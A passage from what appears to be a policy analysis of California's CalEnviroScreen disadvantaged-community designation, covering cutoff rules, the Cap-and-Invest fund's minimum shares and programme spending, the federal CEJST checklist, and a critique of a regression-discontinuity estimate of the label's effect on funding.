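| Carried over from the previous list | none | 307 | 436 |
| Total tracts | 2,005 | 2,310 | 2,704 |
| Share of all tracts | 25.0% | 28.7% | 29.7% |

These totals exclude the tribal lands that CalEPA added in 2022, because the agency maps them by their own boundaries. By these totals, California's "top quarter" is closer to 30% of tracts, and about one designated tract in six is below the current cutoff. If the designated tracts hold a similar share of the population, the 25% minimum is now less than the proportionate share that CalEPA used as its ceiling in 2014.

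Of California's 9,106 census tracts, 73 have no overall score, usually because too few people live in them for reliable population data. Many of the heavily polluted unscored tracts contain ports, airports or heavy industry. CalEPA designates an unscored tract if its pollution burden is in the highest 5% in the state, and nine qualified in 2026.

This category includes only tracts that have no overall score and whose pollution scores are in the highest 5%. State summaries leave out the first condition and describe a much larger group, which would be about 450 tracts. Tracts with an overall score are excluded, so a suburb with some of the worst air in California isn't designated if its residents are healthy and well-off, even though an almost empty port with the same air is.

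CalEPA points out that some of these tracts adjoin high-scoring ones and contain some of the largest pollution sources in their region. Assembly Bill 1550 requires a project to be inside a disadvantaged community, so designating the port probably makes it easier to fund cleaner equipment there, which would help people living next to it.

CalEPA first used the carry-over rule in 2022, when it kept every tract from the 2017 list whatever its new score. It gave continuity of funding as one reason. It also suggested that some tracts might have fallen below the cutoff partly because climate money had improved them. If so, removing them would withdraw the money because it had worked, but it isn't clear that a place that has improved should keep its priority over one that hasn't. The agency didn't estimate how many tracts had fallen below the cutoff for this reason.

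A better argument for the grace period is that small changes in data or method can move a tract across the cutoff, and a tract shouldn't lose grants over a change that may reverse at the next update. But the grace period protects only tracts that were already designated. If two tracts both score just below 75 today, and one was just above 75 in the previous version while the other was just below, only the first is designated.

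The grace period lasts for one update. A tract can be carried over in 2026 only if it overlaps one that qualified in 2022 on its version 4.0 score or pollution burden; having been carried over in 2022 isn't enough. If CalEPA keeps this rule, the 436 tracts will lose their designation at the next update unless their scores rise.

Carry-over also means that the state designates more tracts when OEHHA's revisions to the index change the ranking more. About 85% of the top quarter stayed the same between versions 3.0 and 4.0, so about 15% of that quarter, or 3.8% of all tracts, dropped out and were eligible for carry-over. About 80% stayed the same between versions 4.0 and 5.0, which gives 5%. The actual figures were 3.8% and 4.8%.

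Carrying designations over was simple in 2022 because both versions of the index used the same map. Version 5.0 uses the 2020 census boundaries, which added more than 1,000 tracts and eliminated some old ones. CalEPA compared the two maps and decided that a new tract receives the old designation if at least 25% of it overlaps with an eligible old tract.

If the Census Bureau splits a designated tract in two, both new tracts pass because they lie entirely inside the old one. A new tract that takes 30% of its land from a designated tract and 70% from an undesignated neighbour also passes, and the whole tract gets the label, including the 70% that was not designated before. If only 20% came from the designated tract, the new tract would fail, and the residents of that part would lose their status because the Bureau changed the boundary.

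Such cases seem to be rare. CalEPA found that any threshold from 15% to 50% changed the number of 2022 communities by only two tracts. The 25% threshold therefore matters far less for this test than for the scores.

CalEPA designates all land under the control of federally recognised tribes, without using a score. These tribes are sovereign governments and don't have to give the state the data behind several indicators, including drinking water, pesticide use and asthma. A tribal area can therefore look less burdened than it is. CalEPA treated the missing data as support for designation, and cited a poverty rate of 22% on tribal lands against 13% statewide.

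The 2026 designation adds boundary data from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, which are more complete than the Census Bureau's. A tribe can also ask CalEPA to recognise other land that it controls. Tribes without federal recognition don't qualify this way.

CalEPA wrote in 2021 that it didn't want to exclude communities "solely because they are unable to collect complete data". Residents of Chinatown might make the same argument about indoor air, for which the index has no indicator. The cases differ because the state lacks figures for tribal lands that it has for almost everywhere else, which makes the index's comparison unfair to them in particular. It has no statewide figures on indoor air, so that gap isn't specific to Chinatown. Leaving out a hazard is a choice about what disadvantage means, and an exception for one group of places wouldn't settle that question. In 2021 the agency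 invited suggestions of other places with significant data gaps, but the 2026 list has the same four categories as the 2022 one.

CalEPA posted 41 numbered submissions on the July 2026 draft, but the categories and tract counts did not change in September. The two lists could still contain different tracts, but they probably don't, because OEHHA had already finalised the scores on 1 July.

### What a percentile cutoff implies

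A cutoff at the top 25% of the 9,033 scored tracts puts 2,259 on the list, so one tract can join only if another drops off.

In a hypothetical state with eight tracts, the top two qualify with scores of 60 and 55. A warehouse opens in the third tract, truck traffic increases, and the tract's score rises from 50 to 57. The tract at 55 is now third and loses its place, although its air is no cleaner and its residents are no richer. It could also lose its place if officials corrected an error in another tract's data. After complaints from the Bay Area about the draft of version 5.0, OEHHA corrected four indicators statewide, including diesel and fine particles. Such a correction can change the rank of tracts that nobody complained about.

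The way the Census Bureau divides land also affects which tracts qualify. If it splits four high-scoring tracts in two and all eight halves score highly, they need four more places on the list. But the list covers only the top quarter of the state's tracts, so four additional tracts add just one place, and three tracts near the cutoff drop out. Splitting four low-scoring tracts also adds one place, which lets in one more tract near the cutoff.

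Carry-over only delays these losses. When one tract pushes another below the cutoff, the second keeps its designation until the next update, so the list is longer in the meantime.

Chicago's index is also a ranking. Daouda and Gould quote its stated purpose, which is to produce "a relative, rather than absolute, measure of cumulative impact".

An absolute threshold, such as the New Markets Tax Credit's 20% poverty test, stays the same every year. A tract's status doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, and fewer tracts qualify if poverty falls. But a recession can add hundreds of tracts without adding any money to the fund. A legislature that has reserved a fixed share of a budget therefore has good reason to prefer a relative cutoff, although losing the designation under a relative cutoff doesn't show that a place has recovered.

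### The federal checklist on one tract

The federal Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool designates a census tract as disadvantaged if it meets the thresholds for at least one burden and an associated socioeconomic measure. A tract completely surrounded by disadvantaged tracts also qualifies if it is at or above the 50th percentile for low income.

A hypothetical tract is at the 92nd percentile for diesel pollution, the 85th for asthma, the 40th for flood risk and the 70th for low income. In this example, the threshold is the 90th percentile for each burden and the 65th for low income. The table shows how changes in the tract's figures affect its designation.

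| Situation | Disadvantaged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | Yes | Diesel and low income both reach their thresholds |
| Diesel falls to 89 | No | No burden reaches 90 |
| All three burdens rise to 99, but low income falls to 64 | No | Low income is below 65 |
| The same, and disadvantaged tracts completely surround it | Yes | Low income is above 50 |
| The same, but one neighbouring tract isn't disadvantaged | No | The tract is no longer completely surrounded |

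This checklist method is good at finding places with one severe problem. A poor tract at the 95th percentile for flood risk and near zero for everything else qualifies, but an average across many indicators would hide the flooding. The method tends to miss places with many moderately severe problems, the cumulative burden OEHHA built its index to find. A tract at the 89th percentile on every pollution indicator would fail a 90th-percentile threshold, even though its average would be higher than that of any tract in California, where the maximum is 82.39.

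A checklist also has more cutoffs than an index, so more tracts are close to one. California has a single overall cutoff, while under the federal rule a tract can narrowly miss the cutoffs for diesel, asthma, flooding and income all at once and get no credit for any of them. Some of these tracts still qualify under the federal rule for surrounded tracts, which depends on the status of their neighbours. California's carry-over rule depends instead on a tract's own past status. Neither rule helps an isolated tract that has always been slightly below the cutoff.

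The federal thresholds are also partly relative. If the diesel threshold is the 90th percentile, about a tenth of tracts will reach it however clean the air becomes. The total number of designated tracts can still vary, because fewer tracts qualify when the worst burdens are concentrated in the same places than when they are spread out. If low income at the 65th percentile is the only socioeconomic test, at most about 35% of tracts can qualify under the main rule, however many burdens the designers include.

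Adding an indicator in California therefore changes which tracts are in the top quarter but not how many, so some places lose when others gain. Adding a burden to the federal tool can put more tracts on the list but can't remove any. Campaigners for a new flood indicator would have fewer opponents under a checklist like the federal tool, though the money would have to cover more tracts.

### Comparing places within a region

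Like California, New York uses a composite index, but it designates 35% of its tracts and, according to Daouda and Gould, applies both statewide and regional thresholds to the scores. California uses only a statewide ranking. Its list covers about 30% of tracts once the exceptions are included, so the gap between the two states' shares is smaller than in the headline figures.

The regional thresholds may matter more, since they could include tracts that a statewide cutoff would leave out. A tract might be at the 60th percentile statewide but at the 90th in its region, because most of the worst scores are elsewhere. In California, this would mostly help regions with few tracts near the top of the ranking. In the state's 2014 analysis, one of the nine regions had no tract in the top 25%, and two had none in the top 20%.

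There is a reasonable case for comparing tracts within a region when the index misses a problem common there, such as high living costs, because the tracts being compared then share that problem. The case is weaker when the index is right and one region is cleaner and better off, because a regional threshold would then designate that region's worst-off tracts ahead of tracts elsewhere that are even worse off. If the number of designated tracts is fixed, each tract that qualifies only because of its region displaces one with a higher statewide score.

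## How a designation directs money

The money that California's designation directs comes from Cap-and-Invest, which requires large emitters to hand the state one allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they emit. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a limited number of allowances each year. The state gives about half of them free to utilities and industry and sells the rest at quarterly auctions, according to *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises the legislature on spending. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, expected the February 2026 auction to raise roughly $919 million.

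The revenue goes into the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, and the legislature authorises state agencies to spend it. Some programmes receive money every year under a standing law, and the legislature divides the rest in the annual budget. An agency that receives money runs a grant or voucher programme, takes applications and chooses recipients. The Port of Los Angeles, for example, got $2.5 million through one of CARB's voucher programmes and bought five electric machines for lifting shipping containers.

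The money takes years to reach recipients. According to CARB's *Annual Report to the Legislature on California Climate Investments* (2025), by November 2024 the legislature had appropriated $32.9 billion, agencies had awarded $18.4 billion, and recipients had received $12.8 billion. Delay explains only part of the gap, because the programme table that adds up to the $12.8 billion omits high-speed rail, for which the legislature had appropriated about $7.5 billion. This omission affects most of the percentages the state publishes.

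### What counts towards the minimum shares

Assembly Bill 1550 sets three minimum shares of the fund, which CARB's *Investment Targets for Agencies Administering FY 2024-25 Funds* (2024) describes as follows:

- 25% for projects located in disadvantaged communities and benefiting people who live there
- 5% for low-income households anywhere in the state, or for projects located in low-income communities and benefiting their residents
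- 5% for low-income households and communities outside a disadvantaged community but within half a mile of one

CARB calls all of these groups "priority populations". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, a dollar that counts towards one minimum can't count towards another. Together, the minimums therefore reserve 35% of the fund.

To count toward the 25%, a project must be inside the boundary, and the agency must use a CARB form to show that it gives residents "direct, meaningful, and assured benefits" and meets an important local need. A solar farm on designated land that sells all its power elsewhere might not meet the benefit requirement. A park across the street from the boundary does not count toward the 25%, even if most of its visitors live in the designated tract.

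A 2018 law exempts transit agencies from demonstrating benefits when they spend money from the Low Carbon Transit Operations Program on certain activities. CARB credits 93% of that programme's spending, about $1.1 billion, to priority populations. Some of that credit may therefore be based on the type of spending rather than an assessment of each project.

The minimums apply to the fund as a whole. CARB works out a target for each programme with the agency that runs it, and the targets vary widely. For 2024-25, disadvantaged communities were to get all of a $126 million appropriation for flood protection, 70% of the money for cutting local air pollution and 5% of the money for preventing wildfires. Drinking water had a target of 15%, with another 70% for low-income communities, and high-speed rail had no target.

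### Where the label affects a grant

A designation has the most effect when it determines who is eligible. For example, a state programme called DAC-SASH provides free rooftop solar panels to low-income homeowners in designated tracts. A household with the same income in an undesignated tract can't apply.

A household at an eligible address may still be unable to get the funding. *California Climate Investments 2026 Annual Report Highlights GRID SoCal and Victoria Pacheco* (GRID Alternatives, 2026) describes the Eastside neighbourhood of Riverside, where many households couldn't use DAC-SASH because of a rule about their electricity provider. After three years of meeting residents, GRID Alternatives, the non-profit that administers DAC-SASH, installed free solar panels there with money from another climate programme.

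An agency can also reserve part of a funding round. OEHHA's *Uses of CalEnviroScreen* describes a planning grant programme that reserved 25% of one round for proposals benefiting communities that scored in the top 10% on an early version of the index. According to CARB, the law requires at least 25% of Transit and Intercity Rail Capital Program money to go to projects that benefit disadvantaged communities.

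A programme can instead give designated places extra points when it scores applications. These points matter because applicants ask for $2.40 for every dollar that agencies award. Suppose 24 applicants each ask for $1 million from a programme with $10 million, and their scores run from 60 to 83, one point apart. The top ten win, so the lowest winning score is 74. If the applicant with 65 points gets a ten-point bonus for being in a disadvantaged community, its score rises to 75 and it wins funding in place of the applicant with 74.

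In that example, the bonus moves the applicant up nine places and brings it $1 million. If all 24 applicants were designated, the bonus would have no effect, because every score would rise by ten. A designation's value in a competition therefore depends on which other applicants have it, as well as on the number of points.

Reserving grants for designated places changes who is funded only when too few designated applicants would win on score alone. If a programme reserves three of its ten grants and three designated applicants are already in the top ten, the reservation changes nothing. If only one is, the agency has to pass over two higher-scoring applicants to fund the next two designated ones.

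### Where the money has gone

The auctions had raised $36.2 billion by July 2026, according to CARB's press release *Report shows how billions of Cap-and-Invest dollars continue to benefit California communities* (2026), which covers its latest annual report. Recipients had received $15.5 billion through 122 programmes, and CARB counts $11.4 billion of this, or 76%, as benefiting priority populations.

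The 76% covers both disadvantaged communities and low-income communities and households outside them. Whether that share is high depends on how many Californians belong to these groups, and CARB's release doesn't give that number.

According to the 2025 annual report, projects located in and benefiting disadvantaged communities received 42.8%, or about $4.4 billion, of the $10.2 billion spent under Assembly Bill 1550's rules. Low-income communities and households received 26%, those in the half-mile zone 6.5%, and the rest of California 24.7%.

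The table shows the six largest programmes by spending to November 2024, and a farmland programme for contrast.

| Programme | Spending ($ million) | Projects | Share benefiting priority populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Housing and Sustainable Communities | 2,241 | 151 | 81% |
| Transit and Intercity Rail Capital | 1,670 | 263 | 94% |
| Low Carbon Transit Operations | 1,228 | 1,123 | 93% |
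| Clean Vehicle Rebate | 1,041 | 400,587 | 35% |
| Community Air Protection Incentives | 717 | 9,004 | 84% |
| Forest Health | 532 | 125 | 56% |
| Sustainable Agricultural Lands Conservation | 193 | 127 | 12% |

Transport is the largest category, with more than $5.3 billion. Buildings and energy, which includes housing, received nearly $2.9 billion, and forests and other land almost $2.2 billion. About two-thirds of the 590,000 projects the state counts were rebates to people who bought or leased cleaner cars, so the number of projects is a poor measure of how many neighbourhoods the fund has changed.

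The share of a programme's money that benefits priority populations also depends on its design. The car rebates went to people who could afford a new car, and only 35% of the money benefited priority populations. The farmland programme had an even lower share, and Lim (2025), of the Greenlining Institute, an Oakland organisation that campaigns for racial equity, says it has limited tangible benefits for priority communities. Several programmes that weatherise homes or install solar panels for low-income households reached 100%, because they accept only those households.

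These figures show where projects are and whom agencies expect them to benefit, but not who was paid. A contractor from another county can do all the work on a project that counts fully towards a disadvantaged community's share. Lim calls the data on economic benefits "murky" because the state does only limited tracking of whether the money reaches local businesses, households, tribes or non-profits, and its job numbers are modelled and hard to verify.

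The results for pollution are better, though they also come from modelling. OEHHA estimated in 2026 that 77% of the fund's reductions in fine-particle emissions benefit priority populations.

### Does the 25% minimum matter?

Disadvantaged communities receive 42.8% of spending, far above the legal minimum. Even so, repealing the minimum might still affect how much they receive.

First, if the $7.5 billion appropriated for high-speed rail counts as part of the fund but none of it counts as spending in disadvantaged communities, those communities' share of all spending since 2014 falls to about 27%. This method is harsh, because some of the rail money is unspent and CARB expects the project to benefit disadvantaged communities. But the law refers to the money available in the fund, which includes rail money, so the state has probably exceeded the legal minimum by much less than 42.8% suggests.

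The other reason is that the minimum may affect spending through CARB's targets. An agency that directs 55% of its grants to disadvantaged communities because CARB set that target is responding to the law, even though the state as a whole could meet the minimum with less. Fahnestock (2024), of the University of Southern California's Equity Research Institute, takes roughly this view. Using data to November 2022, she found that money was going to the most disadvantaged tracts and described this as a response to the law's equity goals. The money also went largely to places with more people of colour, although the state doesn't use race to allocate it.

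One would expect that pattern if the law worked, but one would also expect some of it without the law. Bus lines and subsidised apartments received about 40% of the money, and they tend to be in dense, poorer neighbourhoods anyway. Spending totals can't separate the two explanations. Comparing tracts just above the cutoff with tracts just below it is a better test.

Spending targets don't always affect where money goes, because the state may already exceed them. Eligibility rules and scoring points apply regardless of the statewide total, so they can move a grant from one applicant to another even in a year when the state is far above the 25% minimum. Raising the minimum to 30% would probably have changed little in most years, but removing the disadvantaged-community designation from eligibility rules and scoring sheets could have changed a lot.

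### How the 2025 renewal changed the pool

In September 2025 the legislature extended the programme from 2030 to 2045 and renamed it Cap-and-Invest. Assembly Bill 1550's percentages stayed the same, but Senate Bill 840 changed the order in which programmes receive money from the fund.

Before the 2026-27 budget year, the law gave particular programmes fixed percentages of each year's revenue, totalling about 65%, according to the California Senate. High-speed rail got 25%, affordable housing and related programmes 20%, and the transit and rail capital programme 10%. When revenue fell, funding for all of them fell in proportion. Since then, most of these amounts have been fixed in dollars, and some programmes are paid only after others have received their full amount. LAO (2025) notes that this frees money for the legislature's other priorities when revenue is high.

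The table lists the amounts in order of priority. The third column shows the Governor's plan for 2026-27, based on an assumed $3.77 billion in auction revenue. The last column shows CARB's 2024-25 target for spending in disadvantaged communities.

| Recipient | Amount in law ($ million) | Governor's plan ($ million) | Earlier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption, administration and other first claims | about 370 | 370 | none |
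| High-speed rail | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Reserve for the legislature to allocate | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Affordable housing, sustainable communities and farmland | 800 | 566 | 55% |
| Transit and rail capital | 400 | 283 | 65% |
| Community air protection | 250 | 177 | 70% |
| Transit operations | 200 | 141 | 55% |
| Wildfire and forests | 200 | 141 | 5% |
| Safe drinking water | 130 | 92 | 15% |

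The programmes in the last six rows absorb any shortfall and share whatever is left, which under this plan was about 70% of their full amounts. If revenue were 10% lower, these six would lose about 27%, while rail and the reserve would lose nothing. The six include the programmes that send the most money to disadvantaged communities.

If the earlier targets applied to the Governor's plan, disadvantaged communities would get about $718 million from the six programmes, or 19% of the year's auction revenue. In 2024-25, CARB's targets came to 32% of the standing appropriations, including rail, and 43% of the budget's other appropriations. To reach 25% in 2026-27, the state would need about $225 million more from the legislature's reserve. The Governor wanted to spend three-quarters of that reserve on firefighting costs that the state would otherwise pay from its main account.

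This calculation is rough. Agencies often exceed their targets, and CARB can raise them. If rail and the first claims don't count as available money, the share is about 30%. Still, the minimum has been easy to meet until now, and it could become a constraint.

Revenue may also be much lower than the Governor assumed. In May 2026 CARB changed the rules on allowances, and it now expects the fund to receive about $8 billion through 2030. The state's finance department had forecast about $16 billion over the four budget years to mid-2030. The difference is about $2 billion a year, and Ames (2026) projects the same loss. The remaining $2 billion a year would all go to the first three rows of the table, leaving nothing for the other six programmes unless the legislature changed the order.

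CARB's board seems to have seen the danger. When it adopted the rules, it told staff to stress to the Governor's office how important stable funding is for community air protection, transit and affordable housing. Transit, housing, labour and environmental groups have formed a coalition to limit the damage, according to the California Transit Association's *Transit Partners Fight Back on Proposed Cap-and-Invest Cuts*.

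It is unclear who would enforce the 25% minimum if spending fell below it. According to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 39713*, the minimums are requirements for the investment plan that the administration submits to the legislature. But a 2024 law excused the finance department from producing that plan for budget years 2025-26 through 2027-28. CalEPA still describes the minimums as applicable, and nothing suggests that agencies plan to ignore them. For now, the minimums depend heavily on CARB's targets and the legislature's budget.

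The renewal also gave the label a new use. Money for the last six programmes must help cut greenhouse gases or improve "climate change adaptation and resiliency" in disadvantaged or low-income communities, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. A cooling centre that cuts no emissions could therefore be easier to justify in a designated tract than in a richer one.

### Other funders that use the label

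Other programmes have used CalEnviroScreen, but not always with CalEPA's cutoff. According to OEHHA's list of uses, which includes some old entries, the Active Transportation Program for walking and cycling treated the top 10% of scores as disadvantaged. A solar power programme required 100 megawatts of its capacity to be in the top 20% of tracts within each utility company's territory. A tract at the 85th percentile statewide would count as disadvantaged for the climate fund but not for the cycling grants, and its status for the solar programme would depend on which company supplied its electricity.

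Agencies can also use the label to direct inspectors. The state's toxic substances department uses CalEnviroScreen to decide where to concentrate enforcement and groundwater investigations, and a CalEPA task force has used it to choose places for joint enforcement, including Fresno, Oakland and Stockton. This requires no grant money, but it could matter more than a discount on solar panels to someone living beside a leaking site.

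Some laws define "disadvantaged community" differently. In 2024, voters approved Proposition 4, a $10 billion climate bond. The State of California's *Prop 4 Safe Drinking Water Wildfire Prevention Drought Preparedness and Clean Air* (2024) defines a disadvantaged community as one where median household income is below 80% of either the area average or the statewide median, regardless of pollution. The Canal in San Rafael could therefore qualify under the bond, though not under the climate fund.

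### Why eligible places can still miss out

Most of this money goes only to applicants. A designated town may have no grant writer, no engineer to estimate a project's cost and no staff to manage the reporting afterwards. A large city can have all of these in place before a funding round opens.

The size of the grants makes this a serious problem. The average affordable housing project in the first table received nearly $15 million, and the average transit and rail capital project more than $6 million. Those two programmes spent $3.9 billion, about 31% of all spending, on only 414 projects, and few neighbourhood groups could run a project that large. CARB's Community Air Grants averaged about $264,000, which is closer to what a small organisation can manage, but the whole programme had spent only $31 million.

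Raising money from other sources is another obstacle. CARB acknowledges that some communities struggle to raise matching funds, and most of the fund's programmes don't require them. Yet by November 2024 projects had brought in $15.9 billion from federal, local and private sources, more than the $12.8 billion they received from the fund. Many large projects evidently need several funders even when the rules don't require it, which favours applicants that already know how to find them.

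CARB's 2024 guidelines recommend paying some recipients in advance. Otherwise an organisation may have to spend its own money first and claim it back, which is difficult if it has little cash. The guidelines are also meant to make applying easier for tribes. A tribe whose land is designated may still have to negotiate a limited waiver of its sovereign immunity before it can sign a grant agreement.

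The state pays for some help with applications. Its two main technical assistance programmes, one for communities and one for farmers, had spent about $17 million by November 2024, or 0.13% of the total. Other programmes may pay for similar help from their own budgets. CARB counts 3,065 applicants who received assistance.

Estimating how much money places lose for lack of staff is harder. The figure of $2.40 requested per dollar awarded covers only applicants, so it leaves out towns that had no one to write an application. The Greenlining Institute (2024) studied ten years of the fund's spending, including residents' views in Oxnard, Richmond and the Eastern Coachella Valley, and recommended reducing the burdens that priority groups face in getting money. Interviews and discussions like these can identify the barriers, but measuring their cost would require comparing application and success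 rates between designated places with different numbers of staff.

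## What the cutoff did to funding in California

Designated tracts in California receive more climate money than other tracts, but some of that money would probably have reached them without the label. *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the label raised a tract's funding by 104%, which came to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts. The supplement to the article's 2023 preprint explains the method and gives dozens of alternative estimates.

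### Why compare only the tracts near the cutoff

Comparing all designated tracts with all the others can overstate the label's effect on funding, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without the label a tract would get $8,000 for each point of its percentile rank, because poorer and denser places have more bus lines and subsidised flats for a climate fund to pay for. Suppose also that the label adds $200,000, whatever the tract's rank.

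Undesignated tracts run from rank 0 to 75, so their average rank is 37.5, and their average funding is $300,000. Designated tracts have an average rank of 87.5 and average funding of $900,000, of which $700,000 is due to their rank and $200,000 to the label. The $600,000 gap between the two averages is three times the label's effect.

Researchers can adjust only for differences that someone has measured, such as poverty and pollution. A good grants office gives a city an advantage in competing for funding, but CalEnviroScreen's data don't include it.

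In the same example, a tract at the 74th percentile gets $592,000 and one at the 76th gets $808,000. The $216,000 gap is close to the label's true effect. A few more asthma visits or a slightly different survey sample could move a tract two points in rank, so the two tracts are probably much alike, even in ways nobody has measured, except that only the second has the label.

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a cutoff by comparing cases just above it with cases just below. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) gives the example of a college that admits students only if their test score exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that students slightly above and slightly below the threshold are "similar in every way except the ...".

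### The equation and the bandwidth

The comparison of 74 with 76 was still $16,000 too high, because funding rises with rank anyway. To remove this, researchers fit one straight line to the tracts below the cutoff and another to the tracts above it, and measure the gap between the lines at exactly 75. For California, the equation looks like this:

log(funding) = α + τD + β(X − 75) + δD(X − 75) + γZ + error

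X is the tract's percentile rank, the running variable. D is 1 if the tract has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Z is any other characteristics the researchers adjust for, such as poverty, and γ is their effects. β is the slope of the line below the cutoff, and δ is the difference in slope above it. At a rank of 75, both terms with X − 75 are zero, so the two lines differ only by τ, the effect of the label. In the invented example, where funding is in dollars, the line below the cutoff reaches $600,000 at a rank of 75 and the line above it starts at $800,000, so τ is $200,000, the correct effect.

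Taking the logarithm of funding makes τ a proportional effect. Doubling a tract's funding adds 0.69 to the logarithm, whether it goes from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. This stops a few tracts with a $15 million housing project from dominating the result.

The researchers also have to choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff to look. A narrow bandwidth keeps the tracts similar but leaves few of them, so chance affects the estimate more. Over a wide bandwidth, the true relationship may curve, and a straight line will then miss the value at the cutoff. Huynh and colleagues balanced the two problems with a standard formula, the Imbens-Kalyanaraman algorithm, which gave a bandwidth of 3.86 percentile points. Their main estimate therefore uses only tracts ranked between about 71 and 79, roughly 600 of the state's 8,000.

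Some curvature can remain even within a narrow bandwidth, and some confidence intervals allow for it. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) cites the 2014 *Econometrica* paper on these intervals. Huynh and colleagues used the conventional interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is probably somewhat too narrow.

### Checks for sorting and other jumps

The method fails if places can choose which side of the cutoff they land on. In an exam with a pass mark of 60, for example, a kind marker may lift some 59s to 60, and the students just above the mark will then include the marker's favourites. Researchers check for this by counting the cases near the cutoff, because too few just below it and too many just above it suggest that some were moved across.

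A count of tracts meant to detect manipulation of CalEnviroScreen scores has to use the raw scores. Percentile ranks spread tracts evenly by construction, with about 80 in each percentage point, so a count by rank would show nothing unusual even if someone had manipulated the scores.

Sorting around the cutoff seems unlikely. A town can't easily change its number of asthma visits or the results of its unemployment survey, and nobody knows which score will fall at the 75th percentile until OEHHA has scored every tract. The officials who choose the indicators could favour particular places, but only through a formula that applies to the whole state.

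The other standard check is to run the same regression on things the label can't have changed, such as funding before 2017 or whether the tract was on the 2014 list. These should show no jump at 75. If tracts just above the cutoff were much denser than tracts just below it, density might explain a jump in funding.

The preprint and its supplement report neither check, but they contain some indirect evidence on the second. The main estimate, which adjusts for race, poverty and the tract's pollution and population scores, is 103.5% before rounding. Without any adjustment, it is 103.8%. If one of those characteristics jumped at the cutoff and also affected funding, leaving it out should have changed the estimate noticeably. The small difference is reassuring about race and poverty, but less so about unmeasured characteristics.

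### The estimate and its alternatives

Huynh and colleagues used the state's record of climate spending from 2017 to 2021 to add up the money for each tract. They used version 3.0 of the index, which CalEPA adopted for its 2017 list. Of 4,203 funding projects, they removed one with a negative amount and corrected 158 in which the amounts earmarked for particular groups added up to more than the project's total.

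The 95% confidence interval is 62% to 145% for the 104% estimate and $1.56 billion to $2.41 billion for the $2.08 billion estimate. The $2.08 billion comes to about $1.04 million for each of the 2,007 tracts, or $259,000 per tract a year. About 10 million people lived in those tracts, so it is roughly $208 per resident over the four years. The statewide total averages $520 million a year. For comparison, Local News Matters reports that the fund paid $1.3 billion for new projects in 2022.

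The table gives a selection of the published estimates, as percentage increases with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | All projects | Only projects recorded under version 3.0 | Without high-speed rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, narrow bandwidth, adjusted (main method) | 104 (62–145) | 133 (94–172) | 101 (61–140) |
| Same, unadjusted | 104 (60–147) | 135 (95–175) | 104 (63–145) |
| Straight lines, 10-point bandwidth, adjusted | 117 (93–141) | 168 (146–189) | 122 (101–143) |
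| Curved lines, narrow bandwidth, adjusted | 116 (47–184) | 155 (92–219) | 100 (34–165) |
| Machine-learning version (linear model forest) | 114 (74–154) | 152 (116–187) | 109 (72–146) |
| Matching, strictest setting | 93 (68–121) | 127 (101–157) | 87 (65–111) |

Leaving out high-speed rail hardly changes the result. Rail was a concern because the state records its cost in the tracts where contractors build the line, although the passengers will come from much further away. A few very large entries on one side of the cutoff could have produced a jump by themselves.

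The estimates in the middle column are higher, probably because some of the money spent after 2017 followed the earlier list. Vaze (2025), in *Incentivizing the Green Vote?*, a student thesis using the same spending data, explains that a project funded under version 2.0 stays under version 2.0 in later years. A tract's version 3.0 label can't have affected that money, so including it lowers the estimated effect. The middle column may therefore be a better measure of the label's effect, unless the agencies that recorded the version were also the ones that took the label most seriously.

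Huynh and colleagues report that the confidence intervals of all the alternative estimates overlapped that of the main estimate, but one narrowly fails to overlap. It runs from 146.3% to 189.4%, and the main estimate's runs from 61.9% to 145.1%. That exception doesn't threaten their conclusion, because it points to a larger effect. The lowest bound in any published interval is 21%, so none includes zero.

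The researchers also used matching. They estimated each tract's probability of designation from the raw pollution and population data, then paired each designated tract with an undesignated one that had a similar probability. They dropped tracts with no close match, which left an average of 1,151 tracts at the strictest setting.

They call this an orthogonal check, meaning an independent one, but it is not fully independent of the main estimate. The index calculates designation from those same variables, so a designated tract and an undesignated one can look alike mainly when both are near the cutoff. The matched pairs therefore probably include many of the tracts in the main estimate, and they use the same funding figures.

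### 104% or 183%?

Because the equation uses the logarithm of funding, the percentage increase is e^τ − 1 rather than τ. The two are almost the same for small effects, so a τ of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1%, but the gap grows with τ. A τ of 1.04 means the label multiplies funding by 2.83, a rise of 183%.

The published 104% appears to be a τ of 1.04 that was never converted from logarithms to a percentage change. The unrounded interval runs from 61.9 to 145.1, exactly 41.6 on each side of 103.5. Conversion normally stretches the upper side of an interval more than the lower, as it did for the matching estimates in the same supplement. One of them is 92.8, with an interval that extends 24.5 below it and 28.0 above but is symmetric in logarithms. So the authors seem to have converted the matching results but not the regression discontinuity results.

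A symmetric interval doesn't prove that the coefficient was left unconverted, because a common approximation gives symmetric intervals for percentages too. With that approximation, though, the standard error of the main estimate would be about 0.10 in logarithms, not much above the 0.07 for matching. That would be surprisingly precise for a method that uses about half as many tracts and has to fit a slope on each side of the cutoff, so an unconverted coefficient is the more likely explanation. Someone could settle this by running the public code.

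The dollar figure appears to be based on the same number. If a label raises funding by a proportion p, it accounts for p ÷ (1 + p) of what the designated tracts received. With p at 1.035, the label accounts for $2.08 billion of the $4.09 billion those tracts received. The two ends of the interval, 0.619 and 1.451, give $1.56 billion and $2.42 billion, almost exactly the published range.

If 1.04 is a log coefficient, the increase is 183%, with an interval of 86% to 326%. The label would then account for about $2.6 billion of the same $4.09 billion, or $1.3 million per tract. The error would therefore have understated the effect.

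Correcting it would also weaken the agreement between methods. As published, the main estimate of 104% and the matching estimate of 93% look close. In the same units they would be 183% and 93%, so the main estimate would be about twice the matching estimate, though their intervals would still overlap.

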